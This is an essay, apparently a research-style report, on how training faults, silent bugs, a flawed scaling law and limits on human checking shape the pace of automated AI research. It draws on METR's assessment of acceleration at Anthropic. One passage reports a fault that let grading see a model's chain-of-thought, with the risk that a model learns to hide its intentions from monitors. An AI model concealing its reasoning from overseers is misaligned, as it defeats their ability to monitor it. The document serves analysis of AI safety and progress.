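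However, alarms at this stage are often false. A member of the GPT-4.5 team guessed that about half the things that looked really bad turned out to be fine, according to *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations from the discussion. Suppose such an alarm goes off a tenth of the way through the $100 million run. Ignoring it carries an even chance of wasting the remaining $90 million, an expected loss of $45 million. If the whole run takes 100 days, pausing costs about $1 million a day, so the team can afford to spend several days checking whether the alarm is real.

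Losing a single $100 million training run need not ruin a leading company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the loss would have been about 1% of the 2025 figure. The months of delay might harm the company more than the lost money.

### Llama 3's 466 interruptions

During 54 days of Llama 3's training, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, or one every 2.8 hours. It had planned 47 of them, mostly for maintenance, and it attributed about 78% of the 419 unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Because all the chips have to work in step, one broken chip can force the whole job to restart.

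Even so, the chips spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. The lost time therefore averaged less than 17 minutes per interruption. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and people had to do significant work only three times.

The run could absorb so many faults because it regularly saved checkpoints, so a crash cost only the work done since the last one. Saving more often reduces that loss but takes time itself. If a save takes δ minutes, the interval between saves is τ, and a fault occurs every M minutes on average, the share of time lost is roughly

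δ/τ + τ/(2M)

The share of training time lost to saving checkpoints and redoing work after faults is smallest when the time between saves is τ = √(2δM), where δ is the time each save takes and M is the average time between faults. With a fault every 2.8 hours and saves that take ten seconds, the best interval is about seven and a half minutes, and the loss is 4.5%. If each restart takes another five minutes, the total loss is about 7.5%.

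More chips mean more faults. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping interrupted jobs running, cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 chips. With ten times as many chips as Llama 3 used and the same failure rate per chip, a fault would occur about every 17 minutes, and the loss would exceed 40% under the same assumptions about saves and restarts. This helps explain why Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the next tenfold increase in scale would require fault tolerance.

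Engineers still give such faults a lot of attention. In an August 2026 lecture on training language models, Argonne National Laboratory (2026) set aside about 30 minutes for starting a run and about 60 for keeping it running, with checkpoints and automatic restarts among the topics.

Six of the interruptions to Llama 3's training came from silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. Restarting from a checkpoint helps only if the team notices the corruption and has one from before it began. Meta's count includes only the cases it found, so the number of undetected cases is unknown.

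### GPT-4.5's rare crash

The GPT-4.5 team started its run with some known problems unsolved and expected to find others on the way. One problem was a crash that occurred about once every hundred to thousand training steps. Tootoonchian called it "something very easy to dismiss", but the team kept looking for the cause.

While training GPT-4.5, OpenAI's team faced several open problems with seemingly different symptoms and voted on the most likely explanation. The correct one received the fewest votes, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on a discussion of the training run. The fault was in a function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, the open-source library on which much AI software depends. An engineer reading the code noticed a path that most programs never reach, but OpenAI's did. Hamamoto adds that certain patterns of data triggered the bug and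 made the program access the wrong part of memory. Once the engineers fixed the bug, all the symptoms disappeared.

Neither Deciphr AI nor Hamamoto says how long the bug was active or how much it cost, but we can roughly estimate the cost of the crashes alone. If each crash sent the run back to its last checkpoint, and the team saved every 20 steps, the average crash would waste ten steps. That is 1% of the run at one crash per thousand steps and 10% at one per hundred. On a $100 million run, the crashes would waste $1 million to $10 million if nobody fixed the bug.

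The greater risk was that the same bug was also corrupting calculations without causing a crash. Automatic restarts would have hidden the crashes and left that damage in place. The finished model's performance is somewhat reassuring. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* extrapolates from eight Llama 3 models and finds that GPT-4.5 performed about as well as its compute budget predicted, or better. But a comparison with another company's models could easily miss a loss of a few percent.

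The decision to build such a large model may have cost OpenAI more than the bug did. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o per input token, and ten times as much per output token. *GPT 4.5* argues that the model's quality did not justify the expense of running it. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI then used less training compute for GPT-5, because further post-training offered a better return. Checking the training code would not reveal this kind of error, because a model can match its forecast and still be the wrong one to build.

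### Bugs that make a model slightly worse

A silent bug held back SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that the AI company Hugging Face trained in 2025. The model was doing worse than expected after a trillion of the full run's roughly 11 trillion tokens. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) traces the problem to how the software split each layer across several chips. Each chip should have started its part of the layer with different random numbers, but they all used the same seed. The team fixed the bug and restarted training from the beginning.

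Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) presents the bug as one of the messy details that published research tends to leave out. A small test on a single chip would not have caught it, because a model on one chip doesn't need to be split. Going back to a checkpoint would not have helped, because the bug had been present from the first step. The team lost only about a tenth of the planned training because it knew roughly how well the model should have been doing by then.

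Developers can catch errors throughout a large training run by comparing its loss with a forecast from smaller models, but only if the errors change the loss by more than the forecast's uncertainty. If the forecast could be off by 1%, a bug that raises the loss by 0.5% will probably look like normal variation.

Small errors of this kind matter most when they all push in the same direction. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, published in May 2026, recounts a conversation with an unnamed person who blamed many failed runs on such biases. In one story, early training of GPT-4 went badly because the chips added up numbers in a 16-bit format. This format can represent every whole number up to 2,048, but only every second one just above that. Adding 1 to 2,048 therefore gives 2,048, so adding up 10,000 ones one at a time also gives 2,048. Training sums many small corrections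 in a similar way, so many of them could be lost.

The story is hearsay, but the arithmetic behind the warning is sound. If each step adds an error of size ε with a random sign, the errors partly cancel, and the total after n steps is typically about ε√n. If the errors all have the same sign, the total is εn. Over the 1.2 million steps in Llama 3's training schedule, the same-sign total would be about 1,100 times larger than the random-sign total. Training corrects some of the errors along the way, so the gap is smaller in practice.

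The *Notes* describe another fault, which makes the training score look better than it should. Some models send each token to one of several specialised parts, called experts. If later tokens can influence which expert handles an earlier one, the model receives information during training that it won't have in use. The same unnamed person expected new faults like these to keep appearing at each larger scale, and recommended a disciplined process for combining improvements so that their small biases do not accumulate.

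Some training errors don't affect a model's performance but can make the model harder to monitor. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical fault exposed Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the reward system in about 8% of training episodes. Anthropic had meant to exclude that reasoning from grading, because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to hide its intentions. The fault also affected two earlier models. OpenAI used an automated detection system to find a similar mistake in the training of several of its released models, but saw no clear reduction in its ability to monitor their reasoning.

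Redwood Research guesses that a person could have noticed Anthropic's error in a few hours. If 8% of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 has over a 99.9% chance of including at least one faulty episode. An earlier fault at Anthropic affected fewer than 0.01% of samples. Checking 100 samples would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would have required checking about 30,000. Automated checks are the only practical way to find errors that rare.

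### The scaling law that was wrong for two years

The most expensive research error of this period was probably in a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Under this rule, the best number of parameters grows in proportion to C^0.73 and the best number of tokens to C^0.27, where C is compute. A developer following this rule with 100 times the compute would make the model about 29 times larger but train it on only 3.5 times as much text.

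In 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, each roughly with the square root of compute. With 100 times the compute, each should be about ten times larger. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla did better on most tests.

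In the meantime, developers had built very large models and trained them on comparatively little text:

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2021 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
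| Llama 3, as forecast | 2024 | 402 billion | 16.55 trillion | 41 |

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the difference between the two laws to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Their count left out the embeddings, the part of a model that converts tokens into numbers. Embeddings make up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one, and the original study used models of up to only about 1.5 billion parameters, so the omission distorted the slope of the curve.

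Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the old law in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and removed its errors one at a time. They identified three causes: the original study ignored the compute used by the model's last layer, raised the learning rate too slowly at the start for small models, and did not tune the training settings separately for each model size. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had corrected the law but suspected a different cause, the way the learning rate falls later in training, which Porian and colleagues found was not essential.

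Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and training tokens. It implies that a model with Chinchilla's ratio of training tokens to parameters could have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter of the compute. Epoch AI researchers corrected an error in the fit in 2024, and the corrected formula gives about two-fifths. Under either estimate, a better ratio could have saved more than half of Gopher's training compute. The oversized models also cost more to run for every user.

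The field still advanced quickly. GPT-3 was far more capable than earlier language models, and Gopher improved on it. More compute did help, as the law predicted, so developers who followed it built better models each time, though less efficiently than they could have. This success helped hide the error, because a company that trains one large model and sees it beat the last one has no model with a different balance of size and training data to compare it with.

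This is the clearest example of AI research tolerating an undetected error. The error was tolerable because a poor split between parameters and data made models worse only gradually, whereas an error in numerical precision could have stopped a run of the same size from learning at all. Researchers also corrected the scaling law using models much smaller than Gopher, and then needed only one large run to confirm the result.

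### Must improvements be tested at the frontier?

The value or faults of some improvements may not become apparent until a model approaches the largest scale in use. Researchers at Epoch AI point out that testing an innovation at that scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have. If many important improvements need such tests, developers can test only a few of them properly, and thousands of agents with ideas they can easily produce would do little to speed up progress. An agent's false positive would also do much more harm, since it would take the place of another candidate in a rare large run.

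Forethought replies that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs cheaper, and could continue to do so. In one of its examples, the compute needed for a given level of image recognition fell to one eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, halving about every 15 months. At that rate, a $10 million trial would cost about $600,000 after five years. Developers could then repeat more trials with new random seeds and catch more mistakes before the main run.

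Whether better algorithms reduce the compute needed to test an improvement depends on why the improvement needs a large test. Meta's extra math problems stopped helping once a model could reason well. If better algorithms let a smaller model reach that level, researchers can observe the same effect with less compute. But if an improvement has to be tested with, say, a tenth of the final run's compute, and the developer always uses all its chips for the final run, better algorithms will not shorten the test. For a 100-day final run, it will still take ten days on the whole cluster.

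More efficient training does not make a bug that appears only on 16,000 chips show up on a single chip. In a software-only intelligence explosion, though, each new model could run on existing machines, whose faults the engineers already know. The GPT-4.5 team saw failure rates drop substantially as it learned to operate its new hardware. New algorithms would still send calculations through unfamiliar code, as happened when OpenAI's run reached the faulty line in PyTorch. The people or agents in charge of the run would still have to decide whether a rare crash was worth investigating.

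## AI companies' own research: fallible agents and the pace of progress

At the leading AI companies, people still make most decisions of that kind, while agents do more and more of the surrounding work. If the agents' mistakes did serious damage, a company that relied heavily on agents should be making slower progress than before. METR had an unusual chance to check this from August 12 to October 29, 2026, when members of its staff worked at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

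METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared a week later. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers this estimate very uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

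The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because the earlier figures for Anthropic were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

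METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help its competitors move faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the analysis of bottlenecks was among the material removed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether METR considered the time people spend checking agents' work.

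Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document, and that METR used one of that version's indicators to calculate an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

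### Most of the code, a quarter of the research

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to a company securities filing that Infobae reported on in October 2026. Claude has taken on less of the research. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied partly on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

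Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) describes a report in which Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of capability had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

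A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. The two statements are hard to reconcile. AI may have started to help more in the meantime, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant gains the index does not measure.

Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress. *When AI builds itself* reported that Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In the third quarter, according to Infobae, the figure was over 45 times the 2024 level. Research did not speed up nearly that much. If writing code used to take half of a researcher's time and now took none, the researcher would finish projects only twice as fast.

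Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that the eightfold increase still implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's output, though colleagues there disagree. The argument assumes that each line of code is as good as one written before 2025. In Anthropic's survey of its own staff, respondents reported a gain of about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls that figure very unlikely if it means that AI is as useful as having everyone work four times as fast.

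### What human review makes possible

These companies use agents that still fail often. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Progress sped up despite the failures, which is good evidence that research can tolerate many mistakes while people direct and review the work.

Human reviewers catch problems that automatic tests miss. In March 2026, METR researchers reported in the organization's *Notes* that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed a popular coding benchmark's tests. Some of those changes may have worked but been badly written. A company that accepted every change that passed its tests would still take in a lot of code that an experienced engineer would reject.

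Engineers probably can't keep reviewing so thoroughly. Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent a fifth of each day reading other people's code. Reading 45 times as much code with the same care would take nine working days for every day of output. AI-written code may be wordier and easier to skim, but engineers must now be reviewing much of it less carefully than before, or leaving the review to another model. Anthropic's faster progress suggests that the effects of this have been tolerable so far.

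These figures are weak evidence about what would happen under full automation. People led about three-quarters of Anthropic's research in August, so they could drop a bad line of work before other projects came to depend on it. The acceleration also happened while the companies were giving agents far more computing power. At OpenAI, the share of research compute spent on running coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, and Willison (2026) reproduces a chart in which the median researcher there used about $600 worth of agents a day by late August. In a software-only explosion, with no new chips, any extra computing power for agents would have to be taken from experiments or gained through more efficient software.

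### When progress feeds on itself

Research could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips if research effort grows faster than the effort needed for each new improvement. Suppose researchers make AI software twice as efficient. The same chips can then run twice as many agents, which doubles research effort. But the next doubling of efficiency takes more effort than the last, because the easiest improvements have already been made. If it takes less than twice as much, it arrives sooner than the last one did, and the one after that sooner still, but if it takes more than twice as much, progress slows.

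Forethought compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. It finds that software has probably improved faster, which means that each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice the effort. It estimates that efficiency has been doubling about every six months. The comparison already includes the effects of human error, because people were crashing runs and believing false results throughout the period it covers. Agents' mistakes would change the result only if they were more common or more harmful than people's.

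Forethought's condition applies once AI can do all of the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, have a version that also covers partial automation. It multiplies three numbers, and progress accelerates without any growth in staff or chips if their product is greater than one:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

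The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, since efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year. The last number comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a tripling of efficiency is worth about seven points. The middle number is the hardest to measure, but by their calculation it is large enough if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive.

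Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual productivity gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when agents hardly helped engineers. If agents had since made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive, the gain would be about 9% per point. They think fourfold is too high, and a twofold increase would mean about 4% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have required productivity to rise roughly tenfold.

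This suggests that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. But the figure is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising. Two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, called the calibration very loose in a July 2026 note for METR and wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

The model has no separate term for mistakes, so their place in it is an inference. The worked examples below use invented numbers. In all of them, each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.8 times as much effort as the one before, so research without mistakes would accelerate.

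### Failed runs delay an explosion

If half of all training runs fail and the failures are obvious, each useful result takes twice as much compute. That was equally true before the last doubling of efficiency, so with each doubling, the effort needed for the next one still grows 1.8-fold while the number of agents grows twofold. Progress starts at half the pace it would have had, but it still speeds up.

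If the first doubling takes six months without failures, the second takes 5.4 months, and five doublings take about 25 months. If half the runs fail, the first doubling takes 12 months and all five take about 49. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a constant failure rate slows discovery but doesn't change any of the three numbers in the condition, and the threshold remains 15% per point.

The delay would matter a great deal to a company in a race and to a government that wanted time to prepare, but it would not prevent an explosion. If agents became more reliable along the way, progress would speed up further for a while, although raising the share of runs that succeed from 50% to 100% can only double output once.

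A failure rate that rose as research became harder would be more serious. Some of that rise is already in the historical record, because human researchers' ideas also fail more often as the easy ones run out. Forethought's estimate of the effort needed for each doubling includes that part of the rise.

### Human checking sets a speed limit

Now suppose agents take over everything except a final check by a person, which used to take up a fifth of the work and cannot go any faster. If the agents do their part s times as fast as people did, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

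1 / (0.2 + 0.8/s)

However fast the agents become, this never exceeds five:

| Speed of the agents' part | Speed of research overall | Effect of doubling the agents' speed again |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 1.67× |
| 2× | 1.67× | 1.5× |
| 4× | 2.5× | 1.33× |
| 10× | 3.6× | 1.17× |
| 100× | 4.8× | 1.02× |

The last column matters most for an explosion. Each doubling of efficiency takes 1.8 times as much effort as the one before, but even the first doubling of the agents' speed raises the overall pace of work only 1.67-fold, and later doublings raise it less. Software improvements alone would therefore never set off an acceleration in this example, although research could go several times faster than today. Better agents may need fewer attempts, which would leave a little more room for speedup, but the overall pace could still rise at most fivefold.

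In the condition from Cunningham and colleagues, a fixed amount of human checking makes research effort respond less to AI capability. They discuss a shortage of human labour as one possible bottleneck, and say people might remain necessary if, for example, agents lack research taste. The need for human checking can be modelled as the same kind of bottleneck.

That METR saw no obvious bottleneck is weaker evidence against such a limit than it may seem, because a limit that later holds research back badly can be hard to notice when the pace first doubles. If a fifth of the work stayed at human speed, a company would reach 1.9 times its old pace once agents did the rest about 2.5 times as fast as people. Doubling the pace again, to 3.8 times the original, would require agents to do their part almost 13 times as fast as people.

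Companies can raise this speed limit by letting AI do more of the checking. If models took over three-quarters of it, people would do 5% of the original work instead of 20%, and the maximum speed-up would rise from fivefold to twentyfold. People could also check a random sample instead of every result. Both approaches let through some errors that a person checking every result would have caught.

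### Hidden errors can weaken the feedback

Suppose each finding that passes its checks has a 2% chance of being wrong, and a new result is worthless if any finding it depends on is wrong. A result that depends on ten earlier findings is sound 82% of the time. With 50 earlier findings, it is sound 36% of the time, and with 100, 13%.

If every doubling of efficiency adds seven findings to the chain, the share of sound results falls by about 13% each time. Each doubling then takes about 2.1 times as much effort as the last (1.8/0.87), while the number of agents only doubles. Each doubling therefore takes slightly longer than the one before, so progress slows and the explosion eventually ends.

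This kind of error lowers the return to research. If that return starts at 1, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, and doubling the effort normally doubles the discoveries, the same errors would cut it to about 0.83. Each extra point on the capability index would then have to make research about 18% more productive instead of 15%. Human checking that could never be sped up would be a much bigger obstacle, but a company would find it harder to recognize hidden errors as the problem, because researchers would see only that their ideas no longer worked as well as they used to.

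The example makes AI research look more fragile than it is. A language model combines many separate changes, and one that doesn't help usually wastes a little compute without ruining the others. In Prime Intellect's speedrun experiment, an agent could easily remove harmful components later. Developers also built better models for two years while relying on a scaling law that was wrong.

Retesting can limit the damage. If a team retests all the findings a result depends on whenever the chain reaches 20 findings, no result rests on more than 20 that haven't been retested, and at least 67% of results remain sound. Hidden errors then waste a roughly constant share of the work, as crashes do, and the feedback doesn't weaken. This works only if the retest catches mistakes that the original check missed and the team has the resources to run it. Retesting takes few resources for small models, but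 some findings would need a run near the largest scale.

Testing each new model also retests everything that went into it. If false gains had accumulated at Anthropic for a year, its models' benchmark scores should have fallen behind the old trend, but they rose faster. This is fairly strong evidence that hidden errors have not held back the work that benchmarks measure. It provides little evidence about abilities that Anthropic does not test well, and the agents have been leading a sizeable share of the research for only a few months.

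### Fast progress only where checking is cheap

Agents may speed up some kinds of research far more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where verifying a result takes few resources, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, and smaller gains where it takes many, such as designing a new architecture. They show how this difference could produce a burst of progress that then stops.

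Suppose half of training compute goes to a process that agents can improve and half to one that they cannot. If agents make their half ten times as efficient, total compute falls to 55% of what it was, which makes training about 1.8 times as efficient overall. Further work on the same half can never more than double overall efficiency. Some processes also have a natural limit. For example, a kernel that already uses 50% of what a chip can do can at most double in speed, however much research goes into it.

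A burst of progress could also raise test scores more than usefulness. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities alone could sustain an acceleration in algorithmic progress. METR's figure of 1.9 comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is equally consistent with a general acceleration and a narrow one. In the narrow case, research whose results take a lot of resources to check would eventually become the bottleneck, unless agents good at well-specified problems also discovered something that made them better at other problems, such as a method for learning from far fewer examples.

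### Is research too messy to automate?

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, believes that most of the AI research that matters is expensive to check. In 2025, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* disagreed with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which coding agents grow into research agents that first double the speed of AI research and eventually multiply it by a hundred or more.

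For that to happen, Lambert argued, research would have to be limited only by the efficiency of computation and the difficulty of writing code. In practice, researchers look through data, build intuitions, and sometimes start a large run on a hunch. Agents are good at raising a narrow score by trial and error. Lambert thinks such gains are useful but doesn't count them as the sort of idea that led people to train GPT-3.

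One example comes from Lambert's work on Tülu 3, a set of openly published models. The team added a small set of artificial data to teach its model to follow instructions, and the model unexpectedly got better at math and reasoning too. An agent told to raise the math score would have had little reason to try that data. Lambert's other example is an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The problem didn't show up in any obvious test score, and Lambert doubts that AI supervisors could reliably notice such a change.

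In the comments at Interconnects, a reader who considers a software-only explosion likely defended *AI 2027*, pointing out that it already accepts that automating code is not enough. The scenario assumes that agents able to do all the engineering would speed up research only fivefold, and the reader's own guess was threefold. Larger speedups come later, from AI that is better than people at all of research, including its messy parts. *AI 2027* allows about five years of ordinary human effort to get from the first kind of AI to the second, though agents would shorten that time.

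The reader also thought developers could train research taste by rewarding agents for ideas that went on to improve a model, at least at small scale, or for correctly predicting how a training run would turn out. Lambert replied that the estimates were not well grounded. Lambert did not think automated engineering would speed up research fivefold, and attributed the large speed-ups of the past to more computing power rather than greater ability.

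Both sides have gained some support since. Lambert had predicted that progress "will not be an obvious acceleration", and METR's estimate counts against that. The reader had guessed that progress would be two to four times as fast once AI did all the engineering. Anthropic is already near the bottom of that range, while people still direct most of the work. There are also signs that models' research taste is improving. In one of Anthropic's tests, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

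But METR measured well-specified tasks, on which Lambert had expected agents to do well. In the shadow evaluations and InnovationEval, agents had to find a new idea, and they mostly failed. Training agents on small experiments may not fully solve this problem. An agent rewarded for gains on small models could learn to prefer ideas that stop working on large ones, and its developers would need expensive runs to find out.

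Lambert has since restated the argument in a form closer to the arithmetic of errors, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. Lambert accepts that models have become central to their own development, but sets three conditions for an explosion: models must be able to keep improving themselves, each round of improvement must be larger than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three, with more "loss and repetition" as companies add agents and compute, and progress that looks more linear than exponential. Agents in Anthropic's alignment experiments showed this kind of repetition when they came up with similar ideas. If the repetition got worse as the number of agents grew, it would lower the return to research in the same way as hidden errors.

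### Company researchers and academics

Researchers disagreed about the path to automating AI research even before the recent acceleration. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Only two interviewees clearly dismissed the possibility that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

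Each group had an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong, and that academics were too far from the newest systems to see how quickly things were changing. Sceptics answered that believers are more likely to join these companies, which also have investors to impress. But academia rewards criticism, and one participant said that people who raise the subject there risk being taken for cranks.

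The sample is too small and selective to show who is right. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only seven of the 25 who agreed were working at a leading company at the time. The interviews also predate almost all of the period in which METR found faster progress. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave.

Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them said the difficulty is validation, because AI can easily produce many ideas but must also tell the good ones from the bad. A doctoral student added that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the exceptional ideas.

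A scientist at one of the companies described the same ability as the threshold for self-improvement, saying that human time would no longer hold back progress once a model could judge its own answers well enough. In the growth models, a company could then remove the limit on speed without letting hidden errors build up. The weak results on judgment tasks in METR's November tests suggest that models had not yet reached this threshold.
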